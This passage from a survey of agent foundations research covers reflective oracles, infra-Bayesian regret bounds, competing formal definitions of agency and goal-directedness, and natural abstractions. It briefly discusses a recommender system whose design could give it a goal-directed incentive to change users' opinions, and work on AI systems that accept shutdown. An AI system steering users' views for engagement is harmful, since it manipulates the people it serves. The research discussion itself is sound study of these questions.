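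*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) returns to Kalai and Lehrer's original question about players who know the game. The 2016 paper had said the answer followed immediately from its own theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier paper neither stated this fully correctly nor proved it. They construct the missing set of strategies and prove that ordinary Bayesian players converge to an approximate equilibrium. They also extend reflective oracles, which originally handled only outputs of 0 and 1, to any finite set of actions and perceptions.

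The older impossibility theorems don't apply, partly because one of them assumes that the set contains a deterministic equivalent of every randomised strategy, and the oracle's random answers break this assumption. A related theorem shows that players stop randomising if tiny random amounts are added to their payoffs, because a rational player randomises between two options only when they are worth exactly the same. In the new construction, the oracle can influence the players' estimates of the options' values so that they are exactly equal. This is mathematically sound but makes the result less convincing as a description of real players, whose estimates would almost never tie.

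Wyeth and colleagues themselves raise a more basic doubt. They find it hard to justify the requirement that all the players use the same oracle. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts itself. Self-AIXI, which other researchers proposed in 2023, is such an agent. It chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones, whereas AIXI plans them all. Those researchers assumed that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the set of policies it considers, but they did not construct such a set. Reflective oracles provide one, although another technical condition in the 2023 argument for convergence remains unproved.

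MIRI's tool thus solved a problem that game theorists had posed and Hutter had adopted. But the people involved overlapped heavily. Researchers from MIRI and Hutter's group wrote the 2016 paper together, and in Wyeth and colleagues' history, nearly all the progress towards a rich solution after 1993 comes from this small circle.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

Reflective oracles preserve realisability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, by enlarging the set of hypotheses. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that this assumption is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because predicting the world exactly takes far more computation than the agent can perform. Infra-Bayesianism, which they began publishing on in 2020, drops the assumption and lets a hypothesis describe only part of the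 world.

Suppose every second digit in a long sequence is 0 and a very complicated process produces the others. A single probability distribution has to cover all the digits, so a small learner's distributions will all be wrong about the digits from the complicated process. But the learner can still hypothesize that every second digit is 0. Infra-Bayesianism represents this hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions under which it is true. This set is easy to describe and is enough to predict half the digits.

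A set of distributions gives a range of expected rewards instead of one number. The agent assumes the worst. If Ψ is the set and r is the reward, its value is

E_Ψ[r] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[r]

and the agent chooses the action for which this minimum is highest. Suppose action A pays 1 with a probability known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.8, and otherwise pays nothing. Action B pays 0.4 for certain. A's expected reward could be as low as 0.3, so the agent chooses B. A Bayesian who considered every probability in the range equally likely would value A at 0.55 and choose it.

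The Bayesian's choice looks better if A's probability is fixed. In that case, an infra-Bayesian agent could treat each possible probability as a separate hypothesis and test A. The range represents less predictable cases, where A might pay 80% of the time for the first hundred rounds and 30% from then on, perhaps because someone is reacting to the agent's choices. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but people's behaviour can change in response to what the robot did earlier.

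They measure learning by regret, the gap between what an agent earns and what it could have secured if it had known which hypothesis was true. For a true hypothesis M and T rounds,

regret = T × (highest reward per round that M guarantees) − (expected total reward)

in the worst environment that fits M. In the example, the agent can guarantee 0.4 per round, or 400 over 1,000 rounds. If it always chooses B, its regret is zero, even if A would have earned 800. But suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that A pays at least 60% of the time, and this is true. The guarantee is then 600, so always choosing B has a regret of 200. An agent with low regret has to discover this. It can therefore profit from a friendly world, but only if one of its hypotheses describes what makes the world friendly.

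Kosoy and Appel handle Newcomb's problem by letting an imaginary opponent choose the prediction, but giving the agent unlimited reward if its action proves the prediction wrong. The opponent therefore always predicts correctly, and the agent takes one box.

### The newest bounds on regret

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions, each followed by a reward. The best algorithms for ordinary bandits have regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, they lose about 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 1% of the maximum reward per round, and about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.1%.

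Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved a similar bound for problems in which each action has a set of distributions and the hypotheses have a certain linear structure. Her bound grew with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis. A year later, Appel and Kosoy proved a bound that grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, as in the ordinary theory. The new bound still depends on two measures of the sets' shape that have no counterpart in the ordinary theory.

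They also improved a bound by other researchers for tasks with many steps. An agent plays T episodes of H steps each, and at every step it is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions. Apart from constants and logarithms, the two bounds are:

earlier bound: H² × ∛(S × A × T²)
Appel and Kosoy: H × √(S³ × A × T)

If the number of episodes rises a hundredfold, the earlier bound rises about 22-fold and the new one tenfold. But the new bound grows much faster with the number of states. The earlier researchers allowed larger rewards, which accounts for one factor of H. After correcting for this, the new bound is lower only after about 40 million episodes in a problem with 10 states and 4 actions. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm also takes too much computation to be practical, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve regret that grows with the square root of T.

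Appel and Kosoy's proofs adapt a method that Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary learning problems. It measures how much reward an agent can lose while it still can't tell the possible models apart. Appel and Kosoy changed the test for which models look alike, because a vague hypothesis can fit everything that a more specific one predicts. Their version largely determines which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn, meaning that the agent's regret grows more slowly than T raised to some power below 1. The upper and lower bounds on regret still differ noticeably.

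The agent also needs a way to make forecasts. Appel and Kosoy use a prediction market, an idea they took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts keep conflicting with it. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whichever outcome occurs. No bettor can keep winning forever, so the total error is limited.

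### Whether others build on this work

This research passes the first two checks on whether research accumulates. The matching pennies example relies on Leike and Hutter's theorem about dogmatic priors, and the 2025 convergence proof relies on Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Reflective oracles cover every strategy an ordinary program can carry out, and the infra-Bayesian framework includes ordinary learning problems as the case where each set of distributions contains only one.

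The result about bad priors is also one of the field's clearest shared negative results. Before 2015, researchers could present AIXI as optimal while saying little about the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes a solution to the grain of truth problem for a different kind of agent from the original AIXI. Ten years after the negative result, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still warns that a dogmatic prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

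The connection to established learning theory makes infra-Bayesian results easier to build on. A learning theorist doesn't have to share Kosoy's views about AI to understand what a lower regret bound means, or to see that her 2025 bound improves on her 2024 one. The question about a fast algorithm is equally clear to outsiders, who would agree on what counts as an answer. Nobody has as clear a way to measure progress on logical counterfactuals.

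So far, though, infra-Bayesianism has drawn more on learning theory than it has contributed to it. Kosoy wrote her 2024 work as a master's thesis under Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a well-known learning theorist, and the 2025 paper borrows its central method from Foster and colleagues. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) may be a sign of wider use. It cites several introductions to the theory alongside academic work on imprecise probability. The theory was designed to provide worst-case robustness, so the paper is evidence that the idea can work in a learning agent but not that engineers will want it.

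None of this has yet produced a tool in regular use. The closest thing to a successful prediction is Wyeth's about language models, which is only loosely connected to the theory. Infra-Bayesianism has a clearer next step, which is to find a fast algorithm with a good bound. Engineers could then compare that algorithm with existing methods for robots or self-driving cars, two of the uses Appel and Kosoy suggest.

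## Defining and measuring agents and goals

The definitions of AIXI and the infra-Bayesian agents include a reward to maximise. A researcher who examines a trained neural network, by contrast, wants to know whether it pursues a goal at all and, if so, which one and how strongly.

Theorists have proposed several formal definitions of an agent, and two machines are enough to show how they differ. One is a thermostat that turns a heater on when the room is below 20°C and off otherwise. The other is a chess program, a neural network that picks a move from the current position without searching ahead and no longer learns. Most people would call the chess program more of an agent than the thermostat, if they called either one an agent.

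### Coherence and money pumps

The oldest of these answers starts from preferences. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. They set four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
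- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.

Their theorem is that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when some utility function u satisfies

A is at least as good as B ⇔ E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)]

for all lotteries A and B. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. *My research agenda in agent foundations* names this model of rationality as a core framing for Altair's work.

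Money pumps are the usual argument for meeting the conditions. Suppose a more elaborate thermostat prefers 19° to 20°, 20° to 21° and 21° to 19°, and pays 1 cent for each change it prefers. Starting at 19°, it pays to move to 21°, then to 20°, then back to 19°. It has lost 3 cents to return to the same temperature, and it would pay to repeat the cycle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others concluded that capable agents will maximise expected utility, because an agent that does not will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse by its own standards than another it could have followed. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no theorem establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, but they did not prove that an agent that breaks one of the conditions will lose anything.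 Money-pump arguments try to show that it will, but they need further assumptions about how the agent makes a series of choices.

Thornley's main counterexample is an agent that violates completeness. Suppose a heating controller prefers a warm bedroom plus $1 to a warm bedroom alone, but has no preference between either of these and a warm kitchen. This isn't indifference, because a controller that liked the bedroom and the kitchen equally would prefer whichever came with an extra dollar. The controller could swap the bedroom and the dollar for the kitchen, then swap the kitchen for the bedroom alone, and lose $1. It can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the bedroom with the dollar, it would refuse the bedroom alone. It therefore loses nothing, even though no utility function describes its preferences.

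John Wentworth and David Lorell replied later that year that such an agent has a reason to change. They treat it as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose half of all offers are worth 3 to the bedroom member and −1 to the kitchen member, and the other half are worth the reverse. The committee accepts nothing, because the member who would lose from each offer vetoes it. If the members agree in advance to accept everything, each gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 per offer on average, and the committee behaves like a single agent that maximises the sum of their utilities.

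This is a good reason to expect many such agents to become more like utility maximisers. But the argument depends on what offers they expect and whether they can bind themselves, so it isn't the general theorem that Thornley said was missing. Sami Petersen then proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can plan its choices to avoid dominated strategies. This matters for Thornley's proposal to train AI systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, which would be hopeless if every capable agent needed complete preferences.

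Coherence is a poor test of what counts as an agent. A thermostat passes because it can be described as maximising a utility that falls as the temperature moves away from 20°. A chess program sometimes plays a losing move when a winning one is available, so it does not maximise its chance of winning. The thermostat is therefore more coherent than the chess program when each is judged by its obvious goal. If any utility function is allowed, the thermostat, the chess program and even a bottle cap all pass.

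### Two explanations of the same behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated agency as a question about prediction. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from the laws of physics and what the system is made of, while one who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. People predict a chess program's next move by looking for a good move rather than by tracing the currents in its chips. For Dennett, the success of the intentional stance justifies saying that the program wants to win.

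The intentional stance can be applied to almost anything, but it does not always help. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. Dennett considered the thermostat about the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance is worthwhile. He did not give a formula for how much the stance has to improve an observer's predictions, or say which observer should be the judge.

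Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent explanation is a goal, together with the assumption that the system mostly takes the best action for reaching it. Let D be the probability that the device explanations as a group gave to the observed behaviour, and A the probability that the agent explanations gave to it. If both kinds seemed equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

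P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where each balloon was a possible goal. Each possible device was a rule that chose one of four moves based on the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. These inputs can combine in 24 ways, so there are 4²⁴ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ possible rules.

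When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculated odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device rather than an agent. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. They rose to about 98,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because a long, mostly sensible path provides more evidence than a short, perfect one.

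In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the agent explanations included agents that change goals, the odds favoured them over the device explanations by about 700 trillion to one. When every agent had to keep one goal throughout, the odds favoured the device explanations by about a trillion to one. The behaviour was the same in both cases, so the result depended entirely on which kinds of agent the observer considered.

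For the thermostat, the two explanations, "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting", are about equally simple, so the odds stay near even. The chess program resembles another of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward such a network, even though it only reacts to the current position.

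This verdict may change with enough data. Suppose an exact description of the chess network takes 10 million bits. A description of the game and its goal takes only 10,000, but because the network makes mistakes, specifying its actual moves takes another 2 bits per move. The goal gives the shorter explanation for about the first 5 million moves. After that, the mechanical description is shorter, although the network has not changed. An observer with limited memory might still prefer the goal, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative.

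Their most general version has a related problem. If the devices include every possible program, one of them works out what an agent would do and does it. Any agent is then also a device, with a fixed amount of added complexity. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that need a lot of computing time, but since agents' planning would not be penalised, everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. This is a reasonable repair, but the theory doesn't determine how heavy the penalty should be.

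### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in what its actions bring about. A company that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent, since someone who looks only at what the rock does might conclude that its goal is to stop the water.

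To make this precise, they use causal models, which represent a situation as variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each ordinary variable also gets a "mechanism" variable that controls how it depends on its causes. In their example, a mouse on a strip of three squares can step left or right. The ice makes it slip the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability

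0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and stepping left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter makes the mouse slip 75% of the time and it has a chance to learn this, the two probabilities change places and the mouse should start stepping left. Its mechanism responds to a change in the ice's mechanism, which marks its step as a decision.

In a further experiment to find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter changes the set-up so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. It would still respond to changes in where the cheese is even if nothing else depended on the cheese, so the cheese is a goal in its own right. The procedure uses the results of such experiments to produce a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals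 and which belong to the same agent.

By this definition, the thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems trained by reward. The chess program's training process is an agent, but the finished network is not, because it would go on playing the old game if the rules changed. A program that searches ahead using a list of rules might qualify as an agent if someone edited the list.

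Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation, which real chess programs do not do. Another excludes agents that share a goal. When a robot and the human it helps have the same utility, the procedure wrongly treats them as one agent, a drawback for a method meant for AI safety.

Researchers have already used the method to correct a safety argument. In 2021 Tom Everitt and others proposed that a system that recommends articles should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user. They used a causal diagram to argue that the system would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, found the diagram ambiguous. If engineers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how articles influence people changes the model,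 which in turn changes the system's recommendations. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system is then influencing the user in a goal-directed way.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) return to Dennett's idea of prediction to define a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

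The observer needs a model of what someone pursuing the goal would do, and can't assume that they would do it perfectly. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. When there is only one decision, the probability of an action a in this policy is proportional to exp(β × EU(a)), where EU is expected utility. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. If q ranges over these policies, then for a policy π and a utility function U,

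MEG(π, U) = max over q of E_π[Σₜ (ln q(aₜ | oₜ) − ln(1/nₜ))]

where aₜ is the action at decision t, oₜ is what the system observes, and nₜ is the number of actions available.

Suppose the room is equally likely to be too cold or warm enough, and the utility is 1 when the thermostat does the right thing and −1 when it does not. A thermostat that is always right scores ln 1 − ln ½ = 0.69 per decision. If it is right 80% of the time, the best model has β = ln 2, and its score is

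0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

An agent that is always wrong also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

A chess player with 30 legal moves each turn could score up to ln 30 ≈ 3.4 per move, or 136 over 40 moves. The thermostat scores more than that after 200 decisions, so comparing totals from different settings makes little sense. Nobody could compute the chess program's exact score, because that requires the value of every move in every position it might reach.

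MacDermott and colleagues ran two experiments on a laptop. The agent had to travel beside a cliff to reach a goal in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. They measured MEG both for the real goal and for the best-fitting goal that a small neural network could find.

| Squares that count as the goal | MEG for the real goal | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
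| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies were optimal. The real goal's score mostly fell as the goal became easier, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score of the best goal found stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those. In the first row, the best goal found should score at least as high as the real one, but the neural network's search gives only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

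Even occasional mistakes can reduce the score sharply. In the other experiment, a policy that took a random action 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the real goal. This is probably because the model assigns lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, but this policy was as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour. Orseau and colleagues assume that all mistakes are equally likely, so their model would fit this policy almost exactly. Two researchers who both follow Dennett can therefore reach very different conclusions about an error-prone agent if they make different assumptions about its mistakes.

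The choice of target variables matters just as much when measuring maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If researchers leave out the variable that a system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as a measure of evidence for goal-directedness, and warn that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

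### Whether the definitions converge

Logicians proved in the 1930s that several definitions of computability were equivalent, but nobody seems to have proved that any two of these definitions pick out the same systems. The examples of the thermostat and the chess program show that several of them pick out different systems.

| Definition | What the observer needs | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
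| Expected utility | Preferences between lotteries | Coherent | Not coherent if its goal is to win |
| Dennett's intentional stance | A reason to predict the system | Borderline | Agent |
| Orseau and colleagues | Behaviour, possible goals and possible rules | Roughly even odds | Agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | Experiments that change what actions do | Agent only with its designers | Agent only with its training process |
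| MacDermott and colleagues | Behaviour, an environment to test policies in, and target variables | Maximum score for temperature | Probably high for winning, but too hard to compute |

Some of these disagreements arise because the measures use different baselines. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random behaviour, while Orseau and colleagues compare it with a mechanism. After 100 correct decisions, the hypothesis that the thermostat controls the temperature beats random switching by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, to one. It has no advantage over the rule "if it is too cold, start heating", which predicts the same 100 decisions. A researcher could report both results without contradiction.

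MacDermott and colleagues show that Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent in one diagram and none in another, even when both represent essentially the same causal model and differ only in whether they include mechanism variables. MEG is the same for both diagrams. But MEG is worse at telling ends from means. If a thermostat affects whether the pipes freeze only through the room's temperature, its MEG for temperature is at least as high as its MEG for the pipes. MacDermott and colleagues prove this in general. An observer therefore need not look far into the future to find evidence of a goal, but the temperature looks like a goal even if it matters only for the sake of the pipes. Kenton and colleagues designed their experiment of cutting the link to tell whether the temperature is an end or only a means.

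Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of their objections is that a goal can always be specified in more detail. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a thermostat's goal might be to keep the room at 20°, or only to keep its own sensor at 20°. Holding an ice cube to the sensor would distinguish between these two goals, but similar questions would always remain.

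Another objection is that goal-directedness is hard to measure in systems that respond to one another. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on how the other decides, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A researcher who applies a single-agent measure to a chess program has to treat its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

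One of their weaker objections is that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random gets as much cheese as any other policy, so every policy is equally goal-directed. But MEG gives all of these policies a score of zero, which is right if the score measures evidence of a goal. A mouse may want cheese even where there is none, but its behaviour there would not show this.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the argument about goals to other properties of agents. For example, a chess program that always gives the same reply to the same position is adaptive if adapting means any change in output, but not if it means a change in the underlying rule. Kenton and colleagues similarly concede that, in their own method, leaving one variable out of a model can change which of the others count as goals or decisions. A common kind of learning system, in which one part acts and another predicts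 rewards, counts as two agents in a detailed diagram but as one in a simpler diagram.

Agency can depend on a frame and still be scientific. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and this causes no dispute because everyone knows how to convert one into the other. Researchers on agency mostly lack such conversion rules. The theorem about the thermostat and the pipes is a small example, since it relates the scores for two choices of target. Kenton and colleagues provide another by proving that, under certain conditions, a researcher can translate a diagram of mechanisms into a diagram of agents and back without losing anything. Both diagrams belong to their own framework, though, so the result does not connect that framework to anyone else's.

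Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, accepts that there are many definitions and does not try to unify them. His main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. Control theorists describe each part of it as moving towards a set level, with the density ρᵢ in tube i changing at the rate

dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

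where ρᵢ* is the set level and the sum covers neighbouring tubes. The first term also describes a simple heating controller that works harder the further the room is from its setting. To a control theorist, then, the slime mould is a network of thermostats with minimal agency. Developmental biologists see clear goal-directed behaviour, and computer scientists see an optimisation process without a true agent. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an agent, because it has no working memory or mental picture of its goal.

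According to Hallgren, each field has chosen a compressed description that suits what it needs to predict. This explains well why the descriptions differ, but they aren't equally good for every purpose. By his account, cognitive scientists would expect the slime mould to learn nothing from one maze that helps it in the next, while biologists would expect it to cope with new disturbances in ways that simple feedback doesn't explain. Experiments can test both claims. Someone responsible for an AI system needs the description that still works when circumstances change, and can't identify it from a taxonomy of past successes.

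Recent papers have proposed new definitions of agency faster than anyone has connected them. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) ranks agents by level, starting with systems that pursue a goal, then those that switch goals, then those that generate their own. It acknowledges that researchers may disagree about which level counts as an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (October 2026) excludes a robot that follows a predetermined path, because an agent has to work out its course of action as it goes. That would probably exclude the thermostat too. The paper offers its definition only as a conceptual decomposition and leaves a rigorous formal model to future research.

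### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

All the verdicts in the table depend on what a system does or would do, not on how it works inside. But many worries about AI concern its internal structure. If a network contains a model of the world, a goal and a process that uses the model to pursue the goal, it might pursue the same goal in situations its developers never tested. The agent structure problem is to determine when good behaviour implies this kind of structure.

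A process that steers the world successfully in a wide range of environments seems to need a model of which environment it is in and a way of choosing actions accordingly. How to prove this is an open question in Altair's agenda. Altair also wants to be able to examine a machine-learning system and tell whether it is, or contains, an agent.

Lookup tables are the obvious counterexample. A thermostat is equivalent to a table with two rows, "too cold" and "warm enough", and controls the temperature without representing anything else. In principle, a table could also list a good move for every chess position. But there are more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, and a program that fits on a laptop can't store a separate move for each. Altair therefore suggested in 2024 that a theorem should both limit the length of the system's description and require the system to do well in many environments.

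A limit on length excludes the table, but a system that meets the limit may still not be an agent. The chess network might contain thousands of rules of thumb about exposed kings and weak pawns, with nothing that represents winning. Requiring success in more environments makes this less likely, because many of those rules would fail if the pieces moved differently. Kenton and colleagues' test similarly changes the effects of actions. A useful theorem might therefore assume a system that keeps adapting well to such changes and derive something about its internal parts. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) is one of several results that do this for the system's world model.

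In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo start from a machine's internal states and a decision problem in which some facts are hidden. They define when the machine can be interpreted as an agent solving that problem. Its states must consistently stand for beliefs about the hidden facts, changing with new evidence as beliefs should, and it must act optimally given those beliefs and the goal. The definition applies to one machine and one problem at a time. Meeting it shows that the machine can be interpreted as an agent, but does not rule out other good interpretations with different beliefs or goals. Because the definition requires optimal action, it would not cover a chess program that makes mistakes.

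Altair has published a formulation of the problem but no general solution. He began this research in 2022 and expected to have enough for a paper by the end of his third year and a substantial body of results, even if negative, by the end of his sixth (the end of 2027).

### How the five checks apply

Later proofs in this area use earlier theorems, many of them from outside alignment research. MacDermott and colleagues take the form of their most random policies from Brian Ziebart's work on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. They had to change it because doubling every utility changed how goal-directed a system appeared, when it should have made no difference. Kenton and colleagues rely on Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's 2003 result about which decisions in a game depend on one another.

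The definitions accumulate less well. MacDermott and colleagues say that Kenton and colleagues inspired their paper, and they list the faults they wanted to correct, but their measure replaces the earlier definition rather than including it as a special case. Everitt and MacDermott co-wrote both papers, but this overlap did not produce a proof connecting the two. Work on the intentional stance has also involved some of the same people for years. Simon McGregor organised the 2016 workshop that led to *Agents and Devices*, and he and Virgo have since worked on *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

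Researchers outside the field have begun to use and criticise some of these ideas. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of agency in AI systems on Kenton and colleagues' definition, and Rajcic and Søgaard, of the philosophy and computer science departments at the University of Copenhagen, have criticised MEG in detail. Thornley's objection to coherence arguments is the clearest negative result, since it led others to prove what agents with incomplete preferences can do and led him to a proposal for AI systems that accept being shut down.

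None of the definitions has become a standard tool yet. Kenton and colleagues corrected the argument about recommendations by applying their method by hand to a diagram, and the published tests of MEG used a grid with 40 squares. MacDermott and colleagues hope to measure how goal-directed a network is towards variables in its own hidden layers. If that worked, researchers could look for the chess program's goals inside the network as well as in its moves.

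## Abstraction and world models

Anyone who looks for an agent inside a physical system has to decide which details to ignore. A bacterium never produces a copy that matches it atom for atom, so defining "something that copies itself" requires a rule for when two arrangements of atoms count as the same thing. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, John Wentworth guesses that getting this rule right is about 80% of the problem. He has worked mainly on abstraction for several years, now with David Lorell, because he thinks most routes to aligned AI depend on it.

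### Why different minds might share concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds learning about the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. If this is true of people and AI systems, researchers can hope to find familiar concepts inside a neural network and translate them. Otherwise, even full access to the network might not help, because nothing in it would correspond to what people care about.

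Wentworth's standard example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion. If every collision made errors ten times larger, an observer who knew the velocities to ten decimal places would lose all that knowledge after about ten collisions. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box would still help with prediction. This holds for humans, aliens and superintelligences alike, so all of them have a reason to use the concept of temperature.

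Gas is unusually simple, and Wentworth once doubted that people could understand evolved systems in a similar way. Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits helped change his mind. Random mutations can connect genes in almost any pattern, but the networks biologists find have a lot of structure that people can interpret. Wentworth expects the same of neural networks. When researchers find that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, some conclude that the network is too complicated to understand, whereas Wentworth thinks they have picked the wrong units. He may be right, but he could say this after every failed attempt, so testing the hypothesis requires a way to identify the right units.

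His Telephone Theorem of 2021 is named after the game in which children whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is a single yes or no and each child mishears it 10% of the time. After 20 whispers, the answer is right only 50.6% of the time, barely better than a guess. In any chain where each person hears only the one before, information about the original message can never increase, so it must level off. Any information that survives a very long chain must be passed on almost perfectly by the later links, as information about energy is in a gas.

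The theorem doesn't specify how long a chain must be before the answer fades. If each child misheard only once in a thousand times, the answer would still be right 98% of the time after 20 whispers, although it would eventually fade too.

### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that someone adds to a model to explain what they observe, such as the bias of a coin. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make the same predictions with completely different internal workings. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two people, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions but may work differently inside, can be sure of translating Alice's latent into Bob's terms.

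Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both people observe and make the same predictions about. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X₁. Mediation means that X₁ gives no further information about X₂ to anyone who already knows Λ. Redundancy means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ. Temperature approximately meets both conditions when X₁ and X₂ are two distant parts of a gas.

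Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets only the mediation condition. Alice can calculate her latent from X₁ or from X₂. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the results of her two calculations are too. But the two results always agree, so they can be independent only if Alice's latent has just one possible value given Bob's. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

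Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Bob's latent, and ε_red is the larger of the uncertainties about Alice's latent that remain after observing only X₁ or only X₂.

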